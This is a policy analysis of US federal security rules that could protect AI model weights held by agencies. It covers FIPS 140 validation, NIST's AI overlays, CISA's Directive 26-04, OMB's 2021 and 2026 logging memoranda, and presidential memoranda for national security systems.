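Agencies have much less choice about encryption. FIPS 140 governs cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. An approved laboratory must test any module an agency uses to encrypt sensitive information, and the validation programme that NIST runs jointly with Canada must then review it. For stored model weights, the rule would cover the software that encrypts the disks and the separate device that holds the keys.

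The rule is sensible because mistakes in how a product generates or handles keys can make good encryption worthless, and an ordinary buyer cannot see them. Inspectors can also check compliance easily by looking for the module on a public list.

Validation causes delays. Lawlor (2025), whose company tests modules, told a conference that the simplest kind of validation typically takes about a year, including two to four months of testing. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* reports a longer wait, close to two years before a review can begin.

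A change of standard lengthened the queue. NIST began reviewing modules under the current version, FIPS 140-3, in 2022. Only 19 had passed by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, and NIST offered provisional validation to modules submitted before January 2024. eSecurity Planet's *The U.S. Is Falling Behind on Encryption Standards* says the lack of FIPS 140-3 products was "seriously hurting our security posture".

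The position has improved since then. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises commercial cloud services, counted 614 full FIPS 140-3 certifications in July 2026, with 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. New certifications have averaged about 20 a month since February 2024, and at that pace the modules under review would take about 14 months to clear. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, credits NIST with working to shorten the backlog over the previous year. Archer's company sells validated modules and had just submitted a new one, so it sees the process at first hand but also has a reason to stay on good terms with NIST.

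NIST's validation programme, the CMVP, was to move all modules validated under FIPS 140-2 to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Agencies may use modules on that list "for existing systems only", so an agency that builds a new store for model weights now needs a FIPS 140-3 module. It should easily find software to encrypt its disks, but it may have fewer choices for specialised hardware.

Cloud companies whose new module is still waiting for NIST's certificate can keep the outdated module or move to the new version early. FedRAMP tells them to record either one as an open vulnerability, even if they know the new module is safer than the old one. They can avoid this only by switching to a different module that is already certified, which may mean rebuilding part of the service.

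Prescribing methods for protecting weights would probably cause similar trouble. If a rule required validated confidential computing on AI chips, somebody would have to test each new generation of chips, and a queue of a year or two would keep agencies on old ones. Simpler measures, such as a register of copies or two-person approval, would avoid this problem because they need no certified product.

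### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is preparing AI adaptations of the catalogue called overlays, which are ready-made sets of adjustments for one kind of system. An overlay can add, change or remove controls in a baseline and fill in their blanks, so each agency doesn't have to work out the adjustments alone. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned uses: generative models such as chatbots, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST renamed the overlays in October 2026, after a September executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

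The overlay for generative models should be the most useful for an agency that hosts a copy of a commercial model. Pillitteri and Vassilev's scenarios for it include a language model that an organisation runs on its own premises and connects to its own documents. An agency that trains a model would use the overlay for developers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, that overlay would link the controls to earlier NIST guidance on which parts of a generative model are critical for security and how to protect them.

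Progress has been slow. NIST first hoped to issue a draft for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models, with a few sample controls, and set a new target of June for full drafts of that overlay and a general volume on method. The project's page, which NIST updated in late October, still lists the outline as the newest document. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It derives the overlays from its own classification of attacks on AI, and in November it released a new draft of that classification, open for comment until 18 December, so it may also have to revise some of the groundwork.

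It is unclear how well the overlays will protect against the theft of weights. NIST lists weights among the components the overlays address, and in its concept paper, as quoted by CDO Magazine, it promises protection for "the model, model artifacts" and related assets where appropriate. But when Pillitteri and Vassilev listed the risks particular to generative AI, they named poisoning, several kinds of malicious prompt and data extraction, but not the copying of weights. NIST may regard that as an ordinary computer security problem that the existing baseline covers, and the two speakers did say that AI systems need largely the same controls as any other software.

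The outline that NIST (2026) issued in January gives some support to this reading. It assumes that the AI system has a moderate rating and that the organisation already uses the moderate baseline, although NIST asked for comments on this assumption. It adds the control on preventing exfiltration, which the baseline lacks, but includes no limit on outgoing data. The advice accompanying this control is mostly about attackers who extract information from a model by using it, and it suggests that exfiltration may matter less during training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. This seems wrong for a large unreleased model, since the weights can be extremely valuable before training ends.

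Several of the other controls would help. The outline advises giving the programs that train and run a model separate identities, each with access only to the data and model files it needs. NIST also proposes to include encryption of stored information, integrity checks and penetration tests. But most of the text is advice. For 10 of the 11 controls in its summary table, the outline adds only discussion. For the other, on scanning for weaknesses, it also fills in a blank in the control's text but still lets the organisation choose the interval between scans. It doesn't change the wording of a requirement in any of the 11. The outline covers predictive models, many of which are small and of little use to a thief, and the overlays for generative models and developers could be stricter.

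NIST states that organisations "are not required to use" the overlays, so an agency can ignore them for now. OMB could issue a policy memorandum requiring civilian agencies to use them. The Secretary of Commerce could also make an overlay a compulsory standard under 40 U.S.C. 11331. No agency could then waive it, but it would be slow to revise if the methods it named soon went out of date.

NIST could make the control on exfiltration compulsory without a new law or an order from the White House. FIPS 200 requires agencies to use the latest baselines, so if NIST moved the control into the high baseline after public review, every agency with a high-rated system would have a year to adopt it. The change would also apply to every other high-rated system in the civilian government, most of which hold no model, and each agency could still use tailoring to decide what the control meant in its own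 case.

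## Binding directives from CISA to civilian agencies

CISA can act faster than NIST, whose standards change slowly and leave agencies a good deal of freedom in applying them. In a binding operational directive, CISA can order every civilian agency to take a particular step by a particular date. Its main directive of 2026 is about patching, which means installing updates that fix software flaws. The directive covers everything on an agency's ordinary networks, including the servers that hold AI models, but does not single out those servers.

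### How CISA makes a directive

According to the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents*, a directive has to protect federal information or systems from "a known or reasonably suspected information security threat, vulnerability, or risk". CISA can therefore issue one before anyone steals a model from an agency. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers have already used, would probably be enough to show a risk.

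CISA issues directives on behalf of the Secretary of Homeland Security. A directive can specify how agencies must report incidents or deal with urgent risks. It can also impose "other operational requirements" that the Secretary or the Director of OMB considers necessary, a category broad enough to cover how an agency stores a model's weights.

The Secretary of Homeland Security has to consult OMB on CISA's directives, and OMB can revise or repeal any that depart from its own policies. Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) also requires the Secretary to consider NIST's standards and to consult NIST's director about any directive that implements them. If CISA wanted agencies to encrypt stored weights, it would have to consult NIST and would probably end up requiring the same validated encryption modules that agencies already have to use.

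These conditions are not hard to meet. CISA's directive on patching, *BOD 26-04* (2026), ties its requirements to OMB's Circular A-130, which is general enough that a directive on model weights could probably be based on it too.

The heads of civilian agencies must by law comply with CISA's directives on all their ordinary systems. CISA publishes the directives and encourages everyone else to follow them as good practice, one of its officials told AFCEA, an association for military and government communications specialists.

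### The order behind Directive 26-04

In section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump gave CISA 30 days to release binding operational directives and other guidance (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). These were to speed up the defence of civilian systems, expand programmes that supply AI-enabled defensive tools, and help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

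AI models appear in this list as tools for defending other systems. The President did not ask CISA for a directive on protecting the models themselves, but CISA could cite the order's opening policy statement to support one, because the statement includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

CISA issued Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the President signed the order, so it had probably begun the work before the signing. ExecutiveGov reported that the new directive revoked two older ones on patching. Directive 19-02 covered systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Directive 22-01 created CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, a list of software flaws that attackers have already used.

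### Four factors and a range of deadlines

An agency may have far more unpatched flaws than it can fix at once, so Directive 26-04 sorts them by four factors.

| Factor | Question | Who supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Can outsiders reach the affected equipment? | The agency |
| Known exploitation | Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue? | CISA |
| Automation | Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? | CISA |
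| Technical impact | Would the attacker gain partial or total control? | CISA |

CISA publishes its answers for every catalogued flaw, so two agencies with the same flaw on the same kind of equipment should have the same deadline. Agencies have much less room for judgement here than when they assign a FIPS 199 rating.

The deadlines range from three to 60 days. The three-day deadline applies when the equipment is exposed, attackers have already used the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it would give them total control. In that case the agency must also carry out forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether anyone got in before the patch. An agency can leave a flaw until the equipment's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild if outsiders cannot reach the equipment, attackers have not been seen using the flaw, and they cannot fully automate the attack.

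According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*, CISA tested the scheme on data from one large civilian agency. Only 1 percent of the flaws fell into the three-day group, and the agency could have deferred more than 60 percent. One agency is a small sample, but the figures suggest the directive could reduce urgent work overall, even though its shortest deadline is severe.

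Agencies had until 7 August to bring their policies into line, and they have to start meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026. CISA was already setting very short deadlines for individual flaws before December. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported a deadline two days away for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

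In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". They also point out that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch, or those that attackers are exploiting but CISA has not yet catalogued. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because agencies would be able to meet it, though this has yet to be tested.

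The directive leaves agencies some choice of method. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, explains that the deadline depends on the circumstances. For example, an agency may get more time to patch a machine if it takes the machine off the internet. Installing the patch is the default, but an agency that would find this severely difficult can make its case to CISA.

### What the directive does for a model's weights

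Patching helps protect model weights, because an unpatched server is one of the easiest ways in. But none of the four factors that determine the patching deadline concerns what the equipment holds, so a server with an unreleased AI model gets the same deadline as a server with nothing sensitive on it if the flaw and the exposure are the same.

This matters most for the flaws that agencies may defer. Suppose CAISI kept an unreleased model on an internal server that outsiders could not reach directly, and somebody found a flaw in the server's software. If CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, and a person would have to carry out part of the attack by hand, CAISI could wait until the next major upgrade to fix it. But a foreign intelligence service has plenty of people who can do that work, and it would probably break into another machine first and reach the server from inside the network.

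CAISI would be free to patch sooner, and the directive tells agencies to fix flaws as quickly as possible within the deadlines. CISA could also add, as a fifth factor, whether the equipment stores something whose theft nobody could undo. Only the agency could determine that, so the scheme would be less uniform and therefore harder to check than it is now.

An attacker could steal a model well within even the three-day deadline. A connection of 1 gigabit per second could transfer the trillion-parameter model described earlier in 2.2 hours. For weights, the forensic triage may therefore be more valuable than the deadline, since an agency that patches on the second day still needs to know whether anyone stole the model on the first. In its guidance on the directive, CISA recommends that agencies preserve evidence within 24 hours and produce a report within 72. It wants investigators to look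 for signs that an attacker has gathered or removed data, among other things. An agency that finds these signs cannot get the model back, but it can warn the developer and other agencies.

### Contractors and cloud companies

Directive 26-04 binds contractors directly only if their contracts say so. It tells agencies to review their contracts and identify the changes needed to comply. An agency that pays a company to house its model may have to renegotiate before it can require the company to patch within three days.

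FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its own new rules on software flaws compulsory for cloud companies in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP moved the date to 7 December 2026. Companies that have not adopted the rules by then can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. A cloud company that ignores the rules could therefore lose its federal customers, a much more definite penalty than any CISA can impose on an agency.

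### When an agency does not comply

A directive is legally binding, but CISA cannot fine an agency or shut down its systems for missing a deadline. The statute lets the Secretary monitor what agencies do, call meetings with their senior officials and offer technical help. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code, Congress added a power in 2021 to hunt for threats and weaknesses on federal systems, with or without the agency's permission. CISA could perhaps use this power to look for stray copies of a secret model. Financial pressure is left to OMB, which can use its authority over agencies' technology spending to hold them accountable.

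CISA relies heavily on what agencies report. Directive 26-04 requires agencies to keep internal records of their progress and use CISA's tools for automated reporting. CISA (2026) also requires them to let it scan their systems from the internet and to confirm every quarter which addresses and domain names are exposed. The scans let CISA partly check agencies' reports, but they wouldn't help much with a rule on model weights, because a well-run agency keeps its weights where an outside scanner cannot detect them.

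CISA's view of agencies' internal networks is less complete. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme began in 2012 to strengthen the security of government networks. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that some agencies have still not fully implemented it because they lack guidance.

### The record of earlier directives

In 2017, CISA's predecessor issued Directive 18-01, which required agencies to encrypt connections to their public websites and adopt a standard method for rejecting forged email. This is a precedent for mandating specific security methods. Directives 19-02 and 22-01 mostly set deadlines for fixing flaws. According to SecurityWeek, Directive 22-01 required agencies to report their progress on the catalogued flaws but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines.

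Directive 25-01, which CISA issued in December 2024, provides the clearest evidence on compliance. It required agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for cloud software such as email by June 2025, and CISA supplied tools for checking them. The settings included blocking outdated ways of logging in and requiring proof of identity beyond a password.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that 88 of 102 civilian agencies missed the deadline to adopt all the cloud security settings CISA required, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). In February 2026, 78 still had not adopted them all. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives.

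These figures probably make agencies look worse than they are. An agency that missed one setting counts as a failure, just like an agency that adopted none. The inspector general also said compliance had not improved, although ten fewer agencies were failing. Even so, these were fairly ordinary settings in widely used products, and agencies had a list of them and a tool for checking them. Protecting model weights would involve more varied equipment and less familiar methods, so CISA should expect at least as much trouble.

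A stronger enforcer might not solve the problem. In September 2026, the GAO found that most civilian agencies had not carried out OMB's 2023 requirements for networked devices, such as building controls. Agencies fell behind even though OMB has influence over their budgets. Some may lack the money or staff to comply, and threatening to cut their budgets would not help with either.

### The loss of staff at CISA

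CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that at least 998 employees had resigned, been laid off or been transferred. The President's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 positions, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

Officials have since changed course, at least in part. A year into the administration, CISA's acting director said "we have the staff that we need". By March 2026 his successor was planning to hire more than 300 people, according to Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). In June the Secretary of Homeland Security told Congress that rebuilding would take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. CISA still had an acting chief in November, when *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships,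 risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) described the chief's memo to senior staff. On the Secretary's timetable, rebuilding is unlikely to finish before the end of 2027.

Nobody has measured how the cuts affected the directives. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reported complaints from members of Congress that little is known about the cuts' effect on CISA's programmes. The deadline for Directive 25-01 fell in the same months as many of the departures, so understaffing may have contributed to the poor result. But the inspector general pointed to missing powers, which CISA also lacked when it was fully staffed.

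CISA has kept writing directives despite the cuts. A small team can write one, but checking that agencies have obeyed it takes many more people unless software can do most of the checking, as it can for patches. A directive on model weights would need skilled inspectors to test whether an employee or an intruder could copy them. But few civilian agencies are likely to hold weights worth a foreign state's effort to steal, so a small group of specialists might be able to test all of those agencies.

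CISA's influence over AI policy is also uncertain. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the task force on AI's security risks that the President announced in October 2026.

### What a directive on model weights would contain

A directive on AI models could follow the pattern of one proposed for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as heating and power supplies. In October 2026, a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators urged CISA to issue a directive that specifies who is responsible at each agency, draws on existing federal guidelines and sets minimum practices (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). The coalition complains that CISA doesn't know all the devices agencies own. CISA would face the same difficulty with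 model weights, since any employee with a large enough disk can download an open-weight model.

A directive on weights could take most of its parts from this proposal and from directives that CISA has already issued.

| Part of the directive | What it might require | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | One named official at each agency | The proposal on operational technology |
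| Register | Every copy of a non-public model, confirmed each quarter | Quarterly confirmation of exposed addresses in Directive 26-04 |
| Minimum methods | Encrypted storage, separately held keys, two-person approval of new copies | Compulsory settings in Directive 25-01 |
| Check for theft | A search for signs of copying after any serious break-in | Forensic triage in Directive 26-04 |
| Exceptions | Alternatives agreed with CISA | The route for difficult patches in Directive 26-04 |
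| Contracts | A review of terms with any company that houses a model | Contract review in Directive 26-04 |

CISA would first have to decide which models to cover. A register of every trained model would have agencies spend months listing spam filters and other small programs that no foreign state wants, while a size threshold would miss a small model that an agency had fine-tuned on sensitive files. A better test might be whether the agency received the weights in confidence or trained them on nonpublic information. Unmodified open-weight models would then need only the fingerprint check against tampering.

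The minimum methods should work on any equipment, and an inspector should be able to verify them from records. For the most dangerous models, CISA could add a performance-based rule, such as a requirement that no single employee can remove a full copy. Such a rule would suit agencies' varied equipment better than a long list of settings, but it would require skilled testers, whom CISA may not have.

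CISA could stage the deadlines. An agency could compile a register in a month or two, which would show CISA how many models need protection before it settles the more expensive requirements. Directive 26-04 gave agencies 180 days to adopt its patching deadlines. The same period would be reasonable for encryption and approvals but probably too short for buying new hardware. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, so an agency that needed new equipment would have to take the money from something else.

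A future CISA director could also revoke the directive quickly, without asking Congress. CISA revoked two earlier directives when it issued 26-04. That flexibility is partly an advantage, because AI security methods are changing fast and a requirement that seems sensible now may be obsolete in two years.

### What a directive could not reach

CISA cannot issue binding directives for national security systems, which almost certainly include the supercomputer that runs o3 at Los Alamos. The NSA can issue separate directives for those systems. CISA's directives would cover only models on the ordinary systems of civilian agencies. Those models probably include most of the government's everyday chatbots but only some of the models that a foreign state would most like to steal.

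CISA also could not use a directive to protect the original weights on a developer's own computers. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre issued security guidance for developers of the most advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*), but following it is voluntary.

The government's early access to new models falls between these two areas. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 limits the voluntary 30-day reviews to "covered frontier models", which the Director of the NSA identifies by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but the order does not specify any of them. It does not name an encryption method, limit the number of copies or require an agency to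 delete the weights after the review.

The order left these details to the officials who designed the framework, including the Director of CISA. Since the White House has not published the framework, a developer that has not joined cannot easily judge how well its model would be protected. If agencies receive weights under the framework and keep them on ordinary civilian systems, CISA could issue a directive that specifies the minimum protection and publish it so developers can read it. CAISI would probably be among the first agencies affected. For tests on classified systems, developers would have to rely on rules they may not be allowed to see.

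## A detailed White House logging rule and its withdrawal in 2026

OMB can also order civilian agencies to use particular methods to protect their systems, and unlike CISA, it has influence over their budgets. It usually gives such orders in a memorandum, a letter from its director to the heads of departments and agencies. In 2021 OMB issued a memorandum that prescribed in great detail how agencies should log activity on their computers. Most agencies missed its deadlines, and in May 2026 OMB replaced it with a looser one. A detailed memorandum on protecting AI models could easily lead to the same missed deadlines and be replaced too.

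### How an OMB memorandum binds an agency

FISMA requires agencies to comply with OMB's policies, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). OMB can issue or cancel a memorandum without a vote in Congress.

OMB also reviews agencies' spending requests before the President sends a budget to Congress. The 2021 memorandum gave agencies 60 days to assess their logging and send plans and cost estimates to the OMB office that handles their budget. That office could support a request for more storage or press an agency to make one, but only Congress could provide new money.

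Auditors check the results and can embarrass an agency, but they cannot make it comply. For example, the inspector general of the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued the recommendation *Define and implement Event Logging requirements in accordance with OMB M-21-31*. In 2023, GAO recommended that 19 agencies, including Commerce and Energy, finish implementing the logging requirements. Sixteen agreed with its recommendations and three took no position.

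### What agencies had to log

A log is a computer's running record of events, such as who signed in and which files they opened. Federal logging became urgent after a foreign attacker breached SolarWinds, a company whose network management software was widely used across the government. In May 2021, President Biden ordered OMB to set logging requirements. OMB's acting director issued them that August in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021).

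An appendix of about 30 pages lists the records that agencies had to keep for each type of equipment, including phones, mainframes and specific Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services. Young gave each type of record a criticality from 0 to 3, with 0 for those most useful in detecting attacks. Agencies had to keep nearly all of these records for 12 months in easily searchable storage and a further 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. The memorandum also specified the format of the timestamps, down to the millisecond, and required agencies to set their clocks by GPS.

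### What logs can reveal about a stolen model

To steal a model, a thief has to read its weights file and move a copy elsewhere. A log cannot prevent this, but it may hold the only sign that it happened. For ordinary servers and desktop computers, the 2021 memorandum required agencies to log file access, newly attached storage devices, and data transfers to external media or other machines. These records all had a criticality of 0, so an agency needed them to reach even the lowest passing tier.

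These records take skill to interpret. A server opens the weights file every time it loads the model, so an attacker who controls that server may leave much the same trace as ordinary use. Copying the file out of the building is easier to spot, unless the thief does it slowly. At 1 megabit per second, the trillion-parameter model described earlier would take about 93 days to copy, and investigators would need several months of records to see the whole theft. If they learned of the theft only when the model turned up abroad two years later, they would need records at least two years old.

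Logging can also create new copies of a model. The 2021 memorandum required agencies to keep full, readable recordings of network traffic for 72 hours. If staff moved a model between servers during a recording, the recording could contain the model's weights. A rule on model security would have to exempt these transfers from recording or require agencies to protect the recordings as carefully as the model.

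### The audit of 23 agencies

GAO counted how many of 23 large civilian agencies had reached each tier by August 2023, when all should have been at tier 3.

| Tier | Records the agency had to keep | Deadline | Agencies at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Only some of those with criticality 0, or none | None | 17 |
| 1, basic | All with criticality 0 | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | All with criticality 0 to 2 | February 2023 | 0 |
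| 3, advanced | All | August 2023 | 3 |

The three agencies at tier 3 were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work they had begun before the memorandum. The agencies at tier 0 included the Department of Commerce, which contains CAISI, and the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA.

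As with CISA's directive on cloud settings, the scoring made agencies look worse than they were. An agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the tier 1 requirements. An official at one tier 0 agency told GAO that it had completed 98 percent of those requirements.

Officials at 17 agencies said a lack of money or other resources was an obstacle, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had technology gaps or old systems that were hard to adapt, and eight were short of staff. One official thought the work would take more than nine years unless the agency got enough money to hire contractors.

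The rule would have required one agency to collect 70 terabytes of logs a day instead of 7, and to keep them for 30 months instead of a year. That would have taken about 64,000 terabytes of storage, some 25 times what the agency was using. The true figure would have been lower, because agencies could delete recordings of network traffic after 72 hours, but storage would still have been a large and permanent expense.

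### The replacement of May 2026

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) cancelled the old memorandum with immediate effect. Vought, OMB's director, wrote that the memorandum had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. Politics may also have played a part. CyberScoop (2026) describes the change as one of President Trump's revisions of his predecessor's cybersecurity guidance, and Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that OMB had withdrawn two other memoranda in January.

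Agencies must still keep logs, but the new memorandum defines the required logs mostly by their purpose. They must support 11 activities, such as establishing who performed an operation, which items someone opened or changed, and how much data an incident affected. Each agency decides which records to keep for these purposes, which products to use and whether to store everything in one place. It must explain its choices in a plan for OMB and CISA, and give CISA and the FBI its logs on request after a suspected break-in.

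| | 2021 memorandum | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| What to log | Named records for each type of equipment | Whatever supports the 11 activities |
| How long to keep it | 12 months searchable, then 18 months in cold storage | 6 months searchable, and retrievable for a year |
| Equipment covered at the highest compulsory level | All | 90 percent of each system's inventory |
| How OMB measures progress | One tier for the whole agency | Percentage of systems at each level |
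| Time to reach the highest compulsory level | Two years | 320 days after CISA publishes its guide |

CISA (2026) published that guide, the Logging Reference Architecture, on 20 August and called it "outcome-driven". It asks agencies to consider whether they could use their logs to detect and reconstruct an attack, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, notes that it does not prescribe a set of products. The deadlines ran from its publication. Agencies had to submit their plans by 18 November 2026 and must reach the basic level by 18 December and the advanced level by 6 July 2027.

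The new requirements are not fully consistent. The memorandum sets a baseline of six months of searchable logs, but the advanced level requires only three months, and six months is required only at a higher level that has no deadline. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still fall short of the baseline.

The looser rule also lets an agency reach the advanced level without collecting logs from a tenth of a system's equipment, and that tenth could include the server that holds a model's weights. Vought tells CISA to emphasise high-value assets and systems with a high FIPS 199 rating, but an agency that gave an unreleased model a moderate rating might not prioritise the model's server. The memorandum mentions AI only as something attackers use and as a tool for analysing logs.

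### Too much detail or too little money

The argument against the 2021 rule's detail is that it made agencies pay for records they did not need. OMB told agencies to start with their most important systems, but they eventually had to keep the same records for the same time on a system holding public leaflets as on one holding tax returns. Extra funding would have gone to storing logs that nobody was likely to read. The detail also made full compliance very hard, because a whole agency could fall short if one old system could not produce one required record.

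The case for blaming money is that agencies never had a fair chance to pay for the work. Officials told GAO that two years was too short to secure funds for staff, licences and tools. The same executive order also required agencies to install software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. CISA set aside $257 million to help pay for this software and its own network monitoring programme, and by August 2023, 16 of the 23 agencies had the software on at least 80 percent of their machines. The price of logging could also change. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that in 2024 CISA and Microsoft gave a few agencies advanced logging for free, and later extended it to all agencies.

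The success of the monitoring software is good but not conclusive evidence that money helps, because that requirement was also much simpler and an agency could meet it with a fifth of its machines still uncovered.

The rule's detail and its cost were probably parts of the same problem, because the detail determined the cost. OMB asked agencies for cost estimates only after deciding what they had to log. If it had asked first, it could have cut the least useful records or sought the money to store them. The prescribed methods were mostly sound, and the trouble came from applying them to every civilian government system on a single timetable.

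The new memorandum also provides no dedicated funding, so its results will help show whether agencies were held back more by the old requirements or by a lack of money. If most agencies reach the advanced level by July 2027, the old requirements were probably the bigger obstacle, though equipment and skills that agencies acquired while trying to meet them would also have helped.

### The current memorandum on agencies' use of AI

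OMB's existing memorandum on AI deals mainly with how agencies use the technology. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced a Biden-era memorandum and kept some of its elements. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes it as a "more flexible, agency-driven model". A companion memorandum covers how agencies buy AI.

The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. An agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. It must then monitor the system, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must be able to appeal where appropriate, and users and the public must be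 able to comment. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these seven practices and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them.

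None of the seven practices requires an agency to protect a model's weights from theft. Agencies must monitor for harm to the AI's "performance and security", which might catch some tampering, but Vought refers them to the ordinary authorization to operate under Circular A-130 for the security of the underlying system. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and its definition of an agency excludes government laboratories that contractors run for national defence research.

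The high-impact label would be a poor guide to which models need protection from theft. A small model that helps decide who receives a housing benefit is high-impact, but a foreign state would gain little by stealing it. An unreleased model without safeguards that CAISI held only for testing would probably not be high-impact, because no decision about anyone's rights or safety would depend on its output.

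One requirement in the memorandum does mention weights, and it encourages more copies of them. Agencies must share their custom-developed code, including models and weights, with the rest of the government, and where practicable they must release AI code to the public. This saves other agencies from paying for the same work again, but it conflicts with RAND's advice to keep as few copies as possible. Exceptions cover legal restrictions, contracts, and identifiable risks to national security, confidential information or the agency's own systems. They probably cover any model that a foreign state would want, provided the agency recognises the risk. Vought also warns agencies that a model may reveal details of its training data, but tells them not to assume that the model is as sensitive as the data.

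### A memorandum on model security

OMB could require specific protections for model weights without repeating the problems of the 2021 logging rule, mainly because far fewer systems would be involved. Each additional record that rule required affected thousands of machines. If a memorandum covered only nonpublic weights, as suggested earlier for a CISA directive, many agencies would have a few servers to protect and some would have none, so a fairly detailed list of methods would be practical.

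OMB should still ask for cost estimates before it sets the requirements, and set the deadlines for expensive equipment late enough for agencies to include it in a budget request. CISA could put the technical details in a guide, as it now does for logging. It has to review its logging guide at least once a year, so a similar guide on model security could keep up with new chips and attacks.

Logging requirements for these few servers should be stricter than those in the 2026 memorandum. An agency should record every read of a weights file and every large transfer from any machine that can reach one, because with 90 percent coverage a thief could use the 10 percent that goes unrecorded. It should keep these records for longer than a year, which would cost little for so few machines. OMB could ask for results on each method for each model, so that it could distinguish an agency with one gap from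 one that had done nothing.

The AI memorandum's waiver process would also be worth copying, except for its public summaries. Requiring a written reason, a named official and a yearly renewal would discourage agencies from ignoring requirements they found inconvenient. But attackers could learn from a public summary which protections an agency had waived, so agencies should send these waivers only to OMB, CISA and any developer whose model is at risk.

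## Presidential memoranda for national security systems

OMB's rules for civilian agencies do not cover national security systems, which include the classified, military and intelligence networks where the government would run its most sensitive models. The President sets policy for these systems, usually in a memorandum to the officials concerned. President Trump signed two such memoranda in June 2026. In NSPM-11 he told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and officials to write security practices for it. A week later, in NSPM-12, he reorganised the bodies that make security rules for all national security systems.

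### The committee and the National Manager

President George H. W. Bush set up the arrangement for national security systems in July 1990 with National Security Directive 42. The directive created an interagency committee, now the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), to write security policy. It also made the Director of the NSA the National Manager, the chief technical authority on protecting these systems. In January 2022, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 let the National Manager issue binding directives to the agencies that own the systems, much as CISA does for ordinary civilian systems.

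Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) to rescind both documents. He kept the committee and the National Manager but changed who can order what.

The committee's four members are the chief information officers of the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and the federal government as a whole, and the National Manager's deputy. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The committee can order an agency to take "any lawful action" in running a system to counter a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, and the agency must comply. Congress set the same standard for CISA. The committee could therefore require agencies to encrypt every stored copy of a model's weights, or to delete copies they don't need.

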